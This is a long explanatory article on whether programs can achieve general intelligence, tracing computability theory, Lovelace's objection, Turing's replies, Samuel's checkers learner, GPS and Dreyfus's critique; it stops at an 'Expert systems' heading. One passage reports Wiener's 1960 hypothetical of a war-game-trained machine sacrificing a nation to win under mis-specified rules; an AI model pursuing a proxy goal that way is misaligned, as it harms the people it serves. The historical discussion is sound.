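# Can a program solve problems it was not programmed for? The dispute over narrow AI, computation and general intelligence

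## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess, reading a medical scan or holding a conversation. A narrow AI is a system competent only in the task or field its makers built it for. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can solve problems across fields as people do, including fields nobody prepared it for. People have long disputed whether a computer running a program could ever be an AGI. Much of the dispute is about what follows from the claim that a computer does only what it is programmed to do, an early version of which Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843. Some people still take the claim to show that programs are the wrong place to look for general intelligence. Others accept the claim but think this conclusion doesn't follow.

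Part of the trouble is that the sentence can mean several things, and separating them takes a few terms from the theory of computation.

### Programs and the machines that run them

A program is a finite set of instructions that a computer carries out. In a hand-written program, people write the rules that govern its behaviour. For a trained model, they write a general framework, and an automatic procedure then uses data to adjust a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine most of what the model does. A trained model is still a program, because running it consists of multiplying and adding numbers in a fixed order.

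An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for a stated task, such as long division. Logicians have a stricter notion, the effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for it. The method consists of finitely many exact instructions. It produces its result in finitely many steps if they are carried out without error. A person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil. The person needs no insight or ingenuity to do so. This last condition applies only to whoever follows the instructions and does not limit how clever the result can be.

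Alan Turing (1936) gave the idea an exact form in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It reads one square at a time. Its current state and the symbol in that square determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives a small example, a machine that adds two whole numbers. Each number appears on the tape as a row of 1s, with one more 1 than the number itself, so 0 is a single 1 and 3 is four 1s. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts with four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. It erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the 0 between the rows, and changes that 0 to a 1, which leaves an unbroken row of nine 1s. It then moves back to the left end, erases one more 1 and stops.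 The remaining eight 1s represent 7. The program has four working states and six instructions, and it works for any two whole numbers.

Turing also showed how to build a single machine that can do the work of any other, by writing the other machine's instructions on its tape as data. One stretch of tape holds those instructions and another records the imitated machine's progress. The universal machine looks up the instruction that fits the current state and symbol, updates the record, and repeats. Universality means that one machine can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and memory, which is why the same laptop can do accounts and play chess.

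The Church–Turing thesis sets the boundary of "any computation" by stating that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent thesis from a very different definition that did not mention machines. Others added further definitions, and mathematicians proved that all of them pick out the same functions. Many people find that agreement impressive, though equivalent definitions could in principle all share one mistake. Turing gave a more fundamental argument, which began with a human clerk doing sums. The clerk can distinguish only a limited number of symbols, see a limited part of the page at once, and pass through a limited number of relevant states of mind. Turing showed that a machine could reproduce every step such a clerk takes. Nobody has proved the thesis, because it ties an informal notion to an exact one,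 but logicians accept it, and a Turing machine can carry out every effective method examined so far.

The Church-Turing thesis concerns only what a clerk could do by rote, which is less than people often suppose. The physical version, on which a Turing machine can simulate any physical process, is a separate claim that needs its own support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Church's and Turing's arguments do nothing to establish it. The thesis also does not imply that human thinking is an effective method. Anyone who argues from the thesis that thinking must be computable needs that further premise, which the other side denies.

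The definition of computability also assumes a Turing machine with unlimited time and memory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. So a program can exist in the mathematical sense even if no one can run it, and finding it is a further problem.

### Narrow and general

A universal computer can run any program, but it is still a narrow AI when it runs a chess program. Generality, if there is any, is a property of the program, so a computer's universality does not give it the program it would need to be general.

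A domain, such as chess or plumbing, is a field of problems that share objects, rules and goals. According to Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a typical narrow system does only the single task it was designed for, so chess programs and algebra programs cannot do each other's tasks. The boundaries of a domain can be unclear. Chess on a larger board might be a new domain or a slight variation on the old one, and the choice partly determines whether a system that copes with it has gone beyond what it was prepared for.

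Transfer means using what one has learned in one domain to do better, or learn faster, in another. Researchers were studying how to measure it before electronic computers existed. Prior knowledge is whatever a system has, from its makers or its training, before it starts a new task. Any judgement about transfer depends on prior knowledge, because a system that already had the answer has not transferred anything.

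Researchers disagree about what the "general" in AGI should require. Rapaport describes the aim as a single system that does most or all of the narrow tasks in a coordinated way. A thousand coordinated specialised programs might fit that description, whether or not they could handle a task that none of them was built for. The computer scientist Pei Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, separates four readings. First, an AGI might be a system that can solve all problems, a goal that critics have attacked but no AGI researcher has proposed. Second, it might solve every problem that humans can solve, which is the most familiar reading. Third, it might solve every computable problem, which is exact but unrealistic, since AIXI, the mathematical model that best fits this reading, is itself uncomputable. Fourth, it might be able to *try* any problem that can be represented to it, with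 no guarantee of success.

Wang and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described an AGI as having the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". The qualification matters because people need experience too. Someone who has never seen a pipe joint cannot mend a leak, but nobody calls that person narrow, because people can learn. Failing an unfamiliar task on the first attempt is therefore weak evidence against generality. Success is also weak evidence of generality if the makers prepared the system for the task.

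### What the slogan can mean

Someone who says that a computer does only what it is programmed to do may be making any of these claims:

- Every step the computer takes follows from its instructions.
- The programmer can foresee the result.
- The system is competent only where its makers prepared it.

The claim about steps is close to true. Circuits occasionally fail, and many programs take in random numbers or input from the world, but the instructions still determine what the program does with each number or input. This applies to trained models as well as hand-written programs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational system, among the programs that implement effective methods.

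Writers who agree about all this have still given opposite verdicts on the slogan. Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily-Formulated Ideas*, called it a false belief that confuses form with content, because the grammar of a programming language is rigid but what a programmer can express in it is free. The computer scientist Bertram Raphael (1977), in *The Thinking Computer*, called it true "in a certain literal sense" but denied that it restricts the intelligence of computers at all. The two do not really differ, since Raphael granted the claim about steps and Minsky rejected what people infer from it. An unnamed researcher quoted in Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) made both points, calling the slogan indubitably true and adding that it "supports none of the implications that are commonly drawn from it".

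That is an assertion, though, and needs an argument. Addition is a small enough task to provide one.

### Three ways to program addition

Suppose a program's author types in a table of the hundred sums of single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Given 4 + 5, the program looks up 9. Given 12 + 7, it finds no entry and stops. It has only the hundred answers its author put in. All the claims in the slogan are true of this program, and people who find the slogan decisive are probably picturing something like it.

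Now suppose the author types in the rule that children learn at school. The program lines the numbers up on the right and adds the digits in the rightmost column. It writes down the last digit of the sum, carries 1 if the sum is ten or more, and does the same in the next column to the left. For 12 + 7, the right-hand column gives 9 and the next gives 1, so the answer is 19. For 58 + 67, 8 and 7 make 15, so the program writes 5 and carries 1. Then 5, 6 and the carried 1 make 12, so the answer is 125. Two digits and a carry never add up to more than 19, so the carry never exceeds 1 and the instructions cover every column.

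The programmer entered the same hundred single-digit sums, plus a few lines about columns and carrying. Given enough time and memory, this program can add any two whole numbers, including pairs that nobody has ever written down. Each step follows from the instructions exactly as it did with the table, but the program now produces answers that the programmer never entered and did not need to think about, such as the answer to 58 + 67.

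A learner is a harder case because its programmer leaves out the rule and supplies examples, together with a program that searches for a rule to fit them. The program still spells out how to generate candidate rules, how to test them against the examples and when to stop, and a clerk could follow it by rote. It contains no instruction that tells the follower "to figure out for yourself what to do", which is forbidden by a textbook definition from the logician George Boolos and colleagues, quoted in *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods*.

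Suppose the examples are 12 + 7 = 19, 23 + 14 = 37 and 41 + 52 = 93. Ordinary addition fits them, but so does a rule that adds each column separately and drops every carry, because none of the examples involves a carry. For 58 + 67, ordinary addition gives 125 and the other rule gives 15. The examples don't favour either rule, so the learner's answer depends on something else the author put in, such as the rules it can consider and the order in which it tries them.

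That contribution can be very large. A learner that only stores its examples works like the table, but less well. A learner that considers only formulas of the form *ax* + *by* needs just two examples to learn addition. From 12 + 7 = 19 and 3 + 4 = 7 it gets two equations, 12*a* + 7*b* = 19 and 3*a* + 4*b* = 7, whose only solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. It can now add any two numbers, including fractions. But if the same learner is given 12 × 7 = 84 and 3 × 4 = 12, it settles on *a* = 28/3 and *b* = −4, which makes 5 × 5 equal 26⅔. More examples won't help, because no formula of that form can multiply any two numbers. By choosing the form before the learner saw any examples, its author supplied most of what it needed for addition and made multiplication impossible to learn.

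So one can see what the author supplied by inspecting the table or the school rule. For the learner, what was supplied includes the examples, the set of possible rules and the preferences among those rules, and one has to run the learner to see which rule emerges.

### Why the other claims do not follow

A programmer can write a short program that prints the digits of π without knowing in advance what the ten-thousandth digit will be. Creative Computing makes the same point about larger systems, arguing that writing general instructions for adaptive behaviour does not enable anyone to foresee their consequences after millions of operations and long interaction with the environment.

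Turing's 1936 paper contains a stronger result. Some of his machines print digits forever, while others eventually stop printing them. Turing proved that no general process can sort every machine correctly into these two groups. He also proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. The proof rules out a method that works for all machines, even though each machine's instructions determine every step it takes. Individual programs can still be easy to predict, as the adding machine is.

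Programmers can also choose not to plan every step a program will take. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky contrasted programs that list commands in order with programs built from conditional rules, such as a rule to go through a door whenever you are on the wrong side of it. The programmer decides what should happen in each situation without having to know when it will arise. Some programs go further and search, generating possible solutions and testing them. The programmer specifies what kinds of things to try but need not know which will work, so the program can solve a problem that the programmer cannot.

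A program can surprise its author without being general. A chess program may find moves its author never expected and still be useless at algebra. Such surprises are evidence against the claim that a program can do only what its author foresaw, but not against the claim that it can solve only the kinds of problems it was prepared for.

Even if every step a program takes follows from its instructions, it does not follow that the program is competent only where its makers prepared it. That conclusion needs a further premise, that instructions work only for the cases their author had in mind. The school rule for addition refutes this premise as stated, because it also works for sums its author never considered. A sceptic can fairly reply that 58 + 67 is still addition, which is exactly what the author prepared the program for. The example does show competence beyond the cases an author considered,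 but only within one domain. A sceptic may hold that some further obstacle prevents competence from extending to another domain, but this needs a separate argument, because the claim about steps does not establish it.

People who expect no such obstacle usually point to learning. Minsky had in mind programs that would remember their past and meet each new problem with methods like those that had worked best on similar ones. He thought it made no sense to say that a program with that much self-direction does only what it is told. In 1982 this was mostly a forecast, as he admitted, because researchers were only beginning to write programs that could learn or reason by analogy. The researcher in Creative Computing argued instead that humans think and create because of a program that biology gives them and experience then alters, so a computer with a suitable program could do the same. This argument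 does not settle the matter, because many of those who doubt that programs can be general deny that biology gives people a program.

### Two questions

The remaining dispute is over whether some program could be general, and whether people can find one with the methods they use to build narrow systems.

If no program could be general, no method of writing or training programs will produce one. But even if a general program is possible, the second question remains open, because the program might be too long for anyone to write by hand, too slow to run on any computer that people could build, or impossible to reach by the usual training methods. The learner that could add but never multiply is a small example of the last case, because a rule for multiplication existed but the learner's search method could not reach it.

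The questions also call for different evidence. Arguments about computation, brains and what it takes to think are the main evidence on whether some program could be general. Whether existing methods can find such a program depends much more on what people have built and how those systems did on problems their makers had not prepared them for.

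## Can a program do more than its author put in? Lovelace, Turing and Samuel, 1843 to 1960

The claim that a machine does only what people tell it to do is older than any working computer. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose calculator that nobody ever built. Luigi Menabrea, an Italian military engineer, described it in a French article of 1842. Ada Lovelace translated the article and added seven notes of her own, *Notes by the Translator* (1843), which are much better known than the article.

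### What Lovelace said about the engine

Lovelace wrote mostly in praise of the Analytical Engine's generality. Babbage's earlier Difference Engine could only add, starting from values a person had already worked out. The Analytical Engine would take its instructions from punched cards, like those that set the pattern on a Jacquard loom, so it could calculate any function whose operations someone could write out. Lovelace thought it might also work on things other than numbers. If someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music".

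She also stressed that nobody had to know the answer in advance. In one example, the engine eliminates nine unknowns from ten equations. This takes 330 rounds of the same three operations (two multiplications and a subtraction), so three cards are enough. The person who prepares them needs to know only the order of the operations. She hoped the engine would settle cases where human calculators disagreed. Astronomers had published rival values for about 295 numbers describing irregularities in the moon's motion, and they agreed exactly on only 101.

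Lovelace opened the last note, Note G, by warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. In the note's famous sentences, she wrote that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It can follow mathematical analysis but has "no power of anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

She then showed how the engine could follow analysis by giving instructions for computing the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in many formulas. She derived a rule that gives each number from the ones before it. In her numbering, the first is B₁ = 1/6. For the next, the rule gives 0 = −3/10 + 2B₁ + B₃, so B₃ = −1/30. The engine feeds that result back into the rule to get B₅, and can continue indefinitely.

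Given this example, "originate" most plausibly means coming up with the method. The engine produces Bernoulli numbers that nobody gave it, but Lovelace had to find the rule. If she meant this, she accepted that every step follows from the instructions but did not believe that the programmer can foresee the result, since the machine was meant to calculate unknown values. On competence she took a middle position, that the engine could work in any field, perhaps even music, but only after a person had worked out the operations for that field.

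Lovelace's wording leaves open the case of a program that searches for a method its author doesn't know. The method it finds is new to the author, but the machine has still done only what the author knew how to order it to do.

### Turing's replies

Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, after electronic computers had been built. He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He considered Lovelace's claim as one of the objections to the idea that a computer could do well in this test.

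Following the physicist Douglas Hartree, Turing first replied that the evidence available to Lovelace gave her no reason to think the engine could learn, but that this was not evidence that it could not. He then argued that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so if any digital computer can think for itself, the engine could imitate that computer, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program. This argument does not establish that any digital computer can think for itself.

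Turing then considered a variant of the objection, which says that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching, or result from following well-known general principles. Although this does not prove that machines originate anything, it weakens the case for disqualifying a machine because its abilities trace back to its makers, since a person's abilities also trace back to parents and teachers.

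Turing thought the objection was better put as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and he answered, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He admitted that this was largely because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. A critic might say that the surprise comes from a creative mental act by Turing and is no credit to the machine. Turing replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act, so the critic has no reason to discount machines in particular. He traced the objection to a mistaken assumption he thought common among philosophers and mathematicians, that a mind presented with a fact sees all its consequences at once, which would make working them out worthless.

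These are good arguments against the claim that a programmer can foresee everything a program will do, but Lovelace had not made that claim. Delacroix, in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* (2021), objects that Turing replaced the question of whether a machine can originate anything with the question of whether it can surprise us. Many surprises are trivial, and those Turing described came from gaps in his own calculations. Delacroix distinguishes operational autonomy, which a pupil has after mastering long division, from creative autonomy, which involves reinterpreting what others expect. On this view, the Go program AlphaGo needed only operational autonomy even to play a move that no expert had anticipated. In *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Delacroix adds that originating something means challenging shared expectations while remaining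 intelligible to the people who hold them, and that the learning machines of the time arguably could not do this.

The complaint about surprise seems right, since dice surprise people too. But the proposed replacement is harder to find in Lovelace, because Note G contrasts following mathematics with discovering it and doesn't mention social expectations. The replacement also sets a higher bar than general problem-solving does. Someone who works out how to mend a kind of pump they have never seen has solved an unfamiliar problem without challenging anyone's conventions.

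### The machine as pupil

Turing had another reply, which does bear on where methods come from. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues that learning machines mattered to Turing as an answer to Lovelace, rather than to the separate objection from Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal systems. The 1950 paper fits this reading well, since Turing ends his discussion of Lovelace's sentence by promising to return to the question under the heading of learning machines, and later does so.

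Turing proposed writing a program to imitate a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that something so simple would be easy to program. A teacher would send the machine reward and punishment signals, making it more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward and less likely to repeat whatever it did just before a punishment.

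Turing expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine being taught. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do when the teacher lacked that picture.

Turing also addressed an apparent paradox. A computer's rules describe how it will react whatever happens to it, so it seems that learning could not change them. He answered that the rules that change are less fundamental, and he compared the fixed ones to the Constitution of the United States. Congress can pass and repeal laws while the procedure for making them stays the same. So a learning machine still follows its instructions at every step, but its author no longer has to supply the method it ends up using.

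In 1950 this was mostly a plan. Turing said he had taught one such machine a few things, but his methods were too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

### How Samuel's program played checkers

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, gave a much better example in his 1959 paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He chose checkers (draughts in Britain) partly because no known procedure guaranteed a win or a draw. He estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, which would take even an extremely fast machine 10²¹ centuries.

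His program therefore looked a few moves ahead and evaluated the positions it reached. It listed its own legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on, usually at least three moves deep. If a capture was imminent, it looked further, because counting pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading. It stopped at 20 moves because it ran out of memory.

It gave each final position a score, which was a weighted sum:

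score = piece advantage + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*f*₁₆

Each *f* is a number comparing the two sides on one feature of the board, such as how freely their pieces can move. Each *w* is a weight for how much that feature counts, and it can be negative.

The program chose moves on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply with the lowest score, since the program could reach the highest-scoring position only if the opponent cooperated. Suppose one move allows replies leading to scores of +15 and −20, and another allows replies leading to +3 and −2. The first move is worth −20 and the second −2, so the program plays the second. This method of carrying scores back through the tree of moves is called minimax.

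The program described so far does not learn, and Samuel tried two ways of making it do so. In the simpler one, it stored positions together with the scores it had carried back to them. When a stored position turned up at the end of a later three-move search, its score already reflected three further moves, so the program in effect searched six moves ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played good openings and recognised many won and lost endings, but its middle game barely improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice.

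### How it learned the weights

In the other method, the program adjusted its own weights. Samuel had it play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during the game, while Beta kept the same ones throughout. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring formula. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark. After three black marks, the program drastically changed Alpha's formula by setting its largest weight to zero, in case small adjustments had led it into a dead end.

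But Alpha also needed something to learn from between moves. A crude score is more reliable after several moves of look-ahead than when applied to the current board, so Samuel had the program adjust its scores for the current board to match those it got by looking ahead. If Alpha scored a position at 4 and then, on its next turn, searched ahead and arrived at 10, the difference of +6 suggested that the earlier score was too low. Features that had counted in Alpha's favour probably deserved more weight, and features that had counted against it deserved less. The program kept a running record of how well the sign of each feature's contribution agreed with the sign of these differences, and set the weights from that record.

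The program also chose which features to use from a list of 38 that Samuel had written. At any time, 16 were active and the rest were in reserve. After every move, the program put a mark against the active feature with the weakest record. When a feature had eight marks, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the front.

In the first test of 28 games, Alpha started with 16 arbitrarily chosen, equally weighted features and played very badly. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs who tried the program found it tricky but beatable, and by the end it was approaching a level that people described as better than average. Learning was erratic. At least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel then made the adjustments more cautious, and in a second series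 of 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, compared with 16 wins and 12 losses in the first. He warned that the two series were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped the program from passing weights to Beta in some games.

Samuel found that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of play, to beat its programmer at checkers. That is a modest standard if the programmer is a weak player. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) he described a greatly improved version that still could not outplay the masters.

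### What Samuel put in

The program selected 16 features and found the signs and sizes of their weights. Samuel supplied nearly everything else, including the rules of the game, the search, the learning procedure and the list of features. He had tried to score positions by more abstract measures that ignored the usual concepts of checkers, but none worked. He would have liked the program to invent its own features, but he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. But he consistently refused to give it standard openings or other expert advice on how to play.

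Samuel made a small but important contribution by fixing the piece-advantage term himself and not letting the program alter it. He did this because the term defined the program's goal. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have played to lose its pieces, and learning would have made it better at doing so.

Samuel pointed out that the compulsory piece term also prevented a subtler failure. The program learned by making its early scores agree with its later ones, and a formula that counted the squares on the board would make them agree perfectly, since that number never changes. The program would then have nothing to correct and would learn nothing about checkers.

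Lovelace's wording left this case open. Samuel did not know which weights would produce good play, so he could not have ordered the program to use them, but he did know how to order a search for them. If "whatever we know how to order it to perform" covers the search, her sentence is true of his program, but it no longer implies that the program's method came from its author.

### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

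The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* that May, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that nothing can come out of a machine which has not gone into it, arguing that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He cited IBM's checkers program as evidence. By his account, it beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and people who had played it reported originality in its tactics and even in how it weighted its strategy. He conceded that the range of factors it could consider might be rigid.

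Wiener was chiefly worried about control. He allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but a fast machine might have finished acting by then. He imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear war. It could not train on real wars, so it would have to train on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win under those rules.

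Samuel replied in *Science* in September, rejecting the use Wiener had made of his program. He wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*). In a longer extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he makes an exception for malfunctions and explains that the intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", by rules the programmer specified.

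Samuel's argument depends mostly on the word "derived". He counted anything that follows from the instructions as put in by the programmer, so in his sense he had put in the winning weights even though he did not know what they were. For Wiener, anything the designer could not foresee or could not do counted as new. Both descriptions fit the program, and neither man needed to dispute any facts about how it worked.

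Wiener and Samuel agreed that every step follows from the instructions. Wiener was right about foresight, and the 1959 paper is the best evidence, since Samuel described the correct weights as unknown. The program is also a counterexample to Samuel's own phrase on a natural reading, in which "put in" refers to skill. More skill came out than went in, because Samuel could not have given the program a skill at checkers that he lacked.

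The real disagreement was about people. Samuel added in his reply that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as a machine's. He plainly expected readers to reject both. Turing's remark about seeds planted by teaching shows why someone might accept the second, or at least a mild version of it. On that view, the slogan is also true of people, yet they can solve unfamiliar problems.

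Samuel remained critical of Wiener. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified. Yet he also expected computers to move into many of the fields that Wiener had thought closed to them. He evidently saw no conflict between this forecast and his insistence that machines do only what people instruct them to.

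The checkers program gave either side little evidence about whether a program could be competent outside the field its makers prepared it for. It surpassed its author at the game he built it to play, and had no ability at any other. Even at checkers, after 28 games, the version that learned weights had not learned to win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel had expected the program to be narrow, because he had chosen a method that was efficient but "requires reprogramming for each new application". He thought the alternative, a randomly connected network trained by reward and punishment, should lead to general-purpose learning machines. But the networks people could build or simulate in 1959 were tiny compared with those of animals, and he judged that practical devices were a long way off.

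## Hand-written programs meant to be general, 1957 to 1984

Samuel had accepted that his method would need reprogramming for each new use. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted to write the general part of a problem solver once and reuse it. They began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, and *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described it at the end of the following year. In another 1958 paper, quoted in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025), Simon and Newell predicted that machines would come to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

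### How GPS solved a problem

GPS kept its method separate from the facts about any particular problem. The user had to describe the problem's objects (the situations that can arise) and its operators (the actions that turn one situation into another). The user also supplied a starting situation, a goal, a list of the possible differences between two situations, and a table showing which operators reduce which differences.

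GPS used means–ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked the most serious difference, and looked in the table for an operator that would reduce it. If the operator could not yet be applied, GPS made it a new goal to change the situation so that it could, and used the same procedure on that goal. Newell and Simon's example was a father taking his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes the goal. Repair shops have batteries, so the next goal is to contact a repair shop.

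The Tower of Hanoi illustrates the method. The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C. In its small version, three disks start on A with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to get them all to C, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The only operator is moving a disk. According to the psychologist John Anderson (1993), it can be applied only if no smaller disk is on the disk's own peg or on the peg it is going to. A difference is a disk on the wrong peg, and the larger the disk, the more serious the difference.

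GPS therefore starts with the large disk, which should be on C. The other two are in the way, so it considers the medium disk next. That disk has to leave A and stay off C, so it must go to B. The small disk blocks that move and has to stay off both A and B, so GPS makes its first move by putting the small disk on C.

| Move | Disk | From | To | What the move achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small | A | C | Frees the medium disk |
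| 2 | Medium | A | B | Uncovers the large disk |
| 3 | Small | C | B | Clears peg C |
| 4 | Large | A | C | Removes the most serious difference |
| 5 | Small | B | A | Frees the medium disk again |
| 6 | Medium | B | C | Removes the next difference |
| 7 | Small | A | C | Removes the last difference |

The three-disk puzzle takes at least seven moves and has only 27 legal positions, so a computer could also solve it by trying every possibility. With ten disks there are 59,049 positions and the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves, but the same chain of subgoals still leads directly to that solution. Ruiz and Newell describe this chain as a strategy that people can discover while working on the puzzle, after starting with cruder rules such as never moving the same disk twice in a row.

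GPS did not have to work out which disk to deal with first, because the person who described the puzzle had ranked the differences by disk size. If they had reversed the ranking, GPS would have put the small disk on C first, and would then have had to undo the step ranked most important to make further progress.

### Eleven kinds of problem

George Ernst and Newell reported the most thorough test of the program in their book *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969). They gave it eleven kinds of problem, many of them puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, measuring out water with two jugs, and getting missionaries and cannibals across a river without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries. GPS also integrated expressions, proved a theorem in logic, parsed a sentence and continued a series of letters.

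GPS needed a separate description for each kind of problem. For the river crossing, somebody had to decide that a situation consists of how many missionaries and cannibals are on each bank and where the boat is. They also had to define an operator that carries one or two people across, and write down the condition that keeps the missionaries safe. People who read the puzzle in a book do this without noticing, and they ignore irrelevant details such as the width of the river. GPS received a description from which somebody had already removed those details. It also kept nothing from one kind of problem to the next, so solving the Tower of Hanoi did not make it better at the river crossing.

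One of the eleven, the Königsberg bridge problem, has no solution. It asks for a walk that crosses each of seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler had shown in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists, because each of the four pieces of land has an odd number of bridges, and only the pieces where a walk starts and ends can have an odd number. Seeing this requires counting bridges instead of trying out walks. GPS could only try out walks, because its description of the problem contained only walks. Roitblat calls problems like this insight problems, and gives the example of a checkerboard with two opposite corners missing. No arrangement of 31 dominoes can cover it, because every domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour.

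Roitblat's broader complaint is that people turn a messy problem into a well-structured one and leave only the remainder to the machine. This is true of GPS. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes the same arrangement more kindly, as an attempt to build a mechanism that could solve problems in a new area given knowledge specific to that area. Still, GPS handled eleven kinds of problem with one shared method, which Samuel's program could not do. GPS is a counterexample to the claim that a program's method can work only in the field its author had in mind. It is much weaker evidence that a program can enter a new field by itself, because a person first had to prepare the problems in each field.

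Generality also made GPS weaker at specific tasks. James Slagle's program SAINT, which only did integration, had solved 84 of 86 calculus problems in the early 1960s, while GPS managed only simple integrals. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, describes power versus generality as one of the field's disputes from about 1965 to 1975. The early programs did single difficult tasks well but had no common sense, so researchers turned to small artificial problems, such as how a monkey might use a box to reach some bananas, hoping to learn how ordinary reasoning works.

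### Dreyfus on what rules leave out

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that GPS left the intelligent part of the work to people. He set out his case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, and at greater length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

Dreyfus's central argument concerned how a program could tell which facts are relevant. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its past races, the jockey and the competition. A program could do the same, perhaps well. But the result may depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list every such fact in advance, and a program that had to check them all would never finish. A rule for deciding which facts matter in each context wouldn't solve the problem, because the program would need another rule to decide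 which facts matter for recognising the context. Dreyfus concluded that people don't use rules to pick out what is relevant. He thought some things stand out to them because they are already in a situation, with a body and purposes.

Hubert Dreyfus made a similar argument about skill. He argued that a chess master sees at once which part of the board matters and only then works through possible moves, whereas a program has to work through moves from the start. In 1980 he and his brother Stuart added that beginners follow explicit rules and experts no longer do. On their account, experts who are asked for their rules will give the rules a beginner uses.

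AI researchers mostly reacted with irritation. In a long 1968 rebuttal subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, Seymour Papert of MIT accused Dreyfus of misdescribing the programs and treating their current failures as permanent. Dreyfus had emphasized how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT beat him. Dreyfus replied, fairly enough, that he had reported how badly the programs played and never claimed that they could not improve. Newell thought such exchanges followed a pattern, in which sceptics denied machines whichever ability looked problematic at the time. By his account, they denied machines purpose in the 1940s and intelligence in the 1950s, and in the 1960s they said that machines might solve problems but could never really learn.

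Minsky replied more constructively in 1974, proposing that programs store knowledge in frames. A frame is a set of expectations about a familiar situation, such as a child's birthday party. Once a program has picked the right frame, it can use those expectations to narrow down what is relevant. Dreyfus answered that picking the right frame already required determining what was relevant, which was the original problem.

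A computer carries out its rules without needing further rules for applying them, so the regress is less damaging than it looks. GPS, for example, never had to check whether its table of differences was relevant. The argument about skill does not rule out computation in the expert either. Samuel's program played better by using weights that nobody had stated as rules. The arguments do support a practical claim, that people cannot write down in advance everything that might matter. Dreyfus allowed that a computer might in principle simulate the physics of a brain, so he was mainly objecting to the attempt to capture thought in explicit rules. This was a good objection to programs like GPS, and most researchers responded to it, intentionally or not, by choosing fields where fewer things could matter.

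### Expert systems

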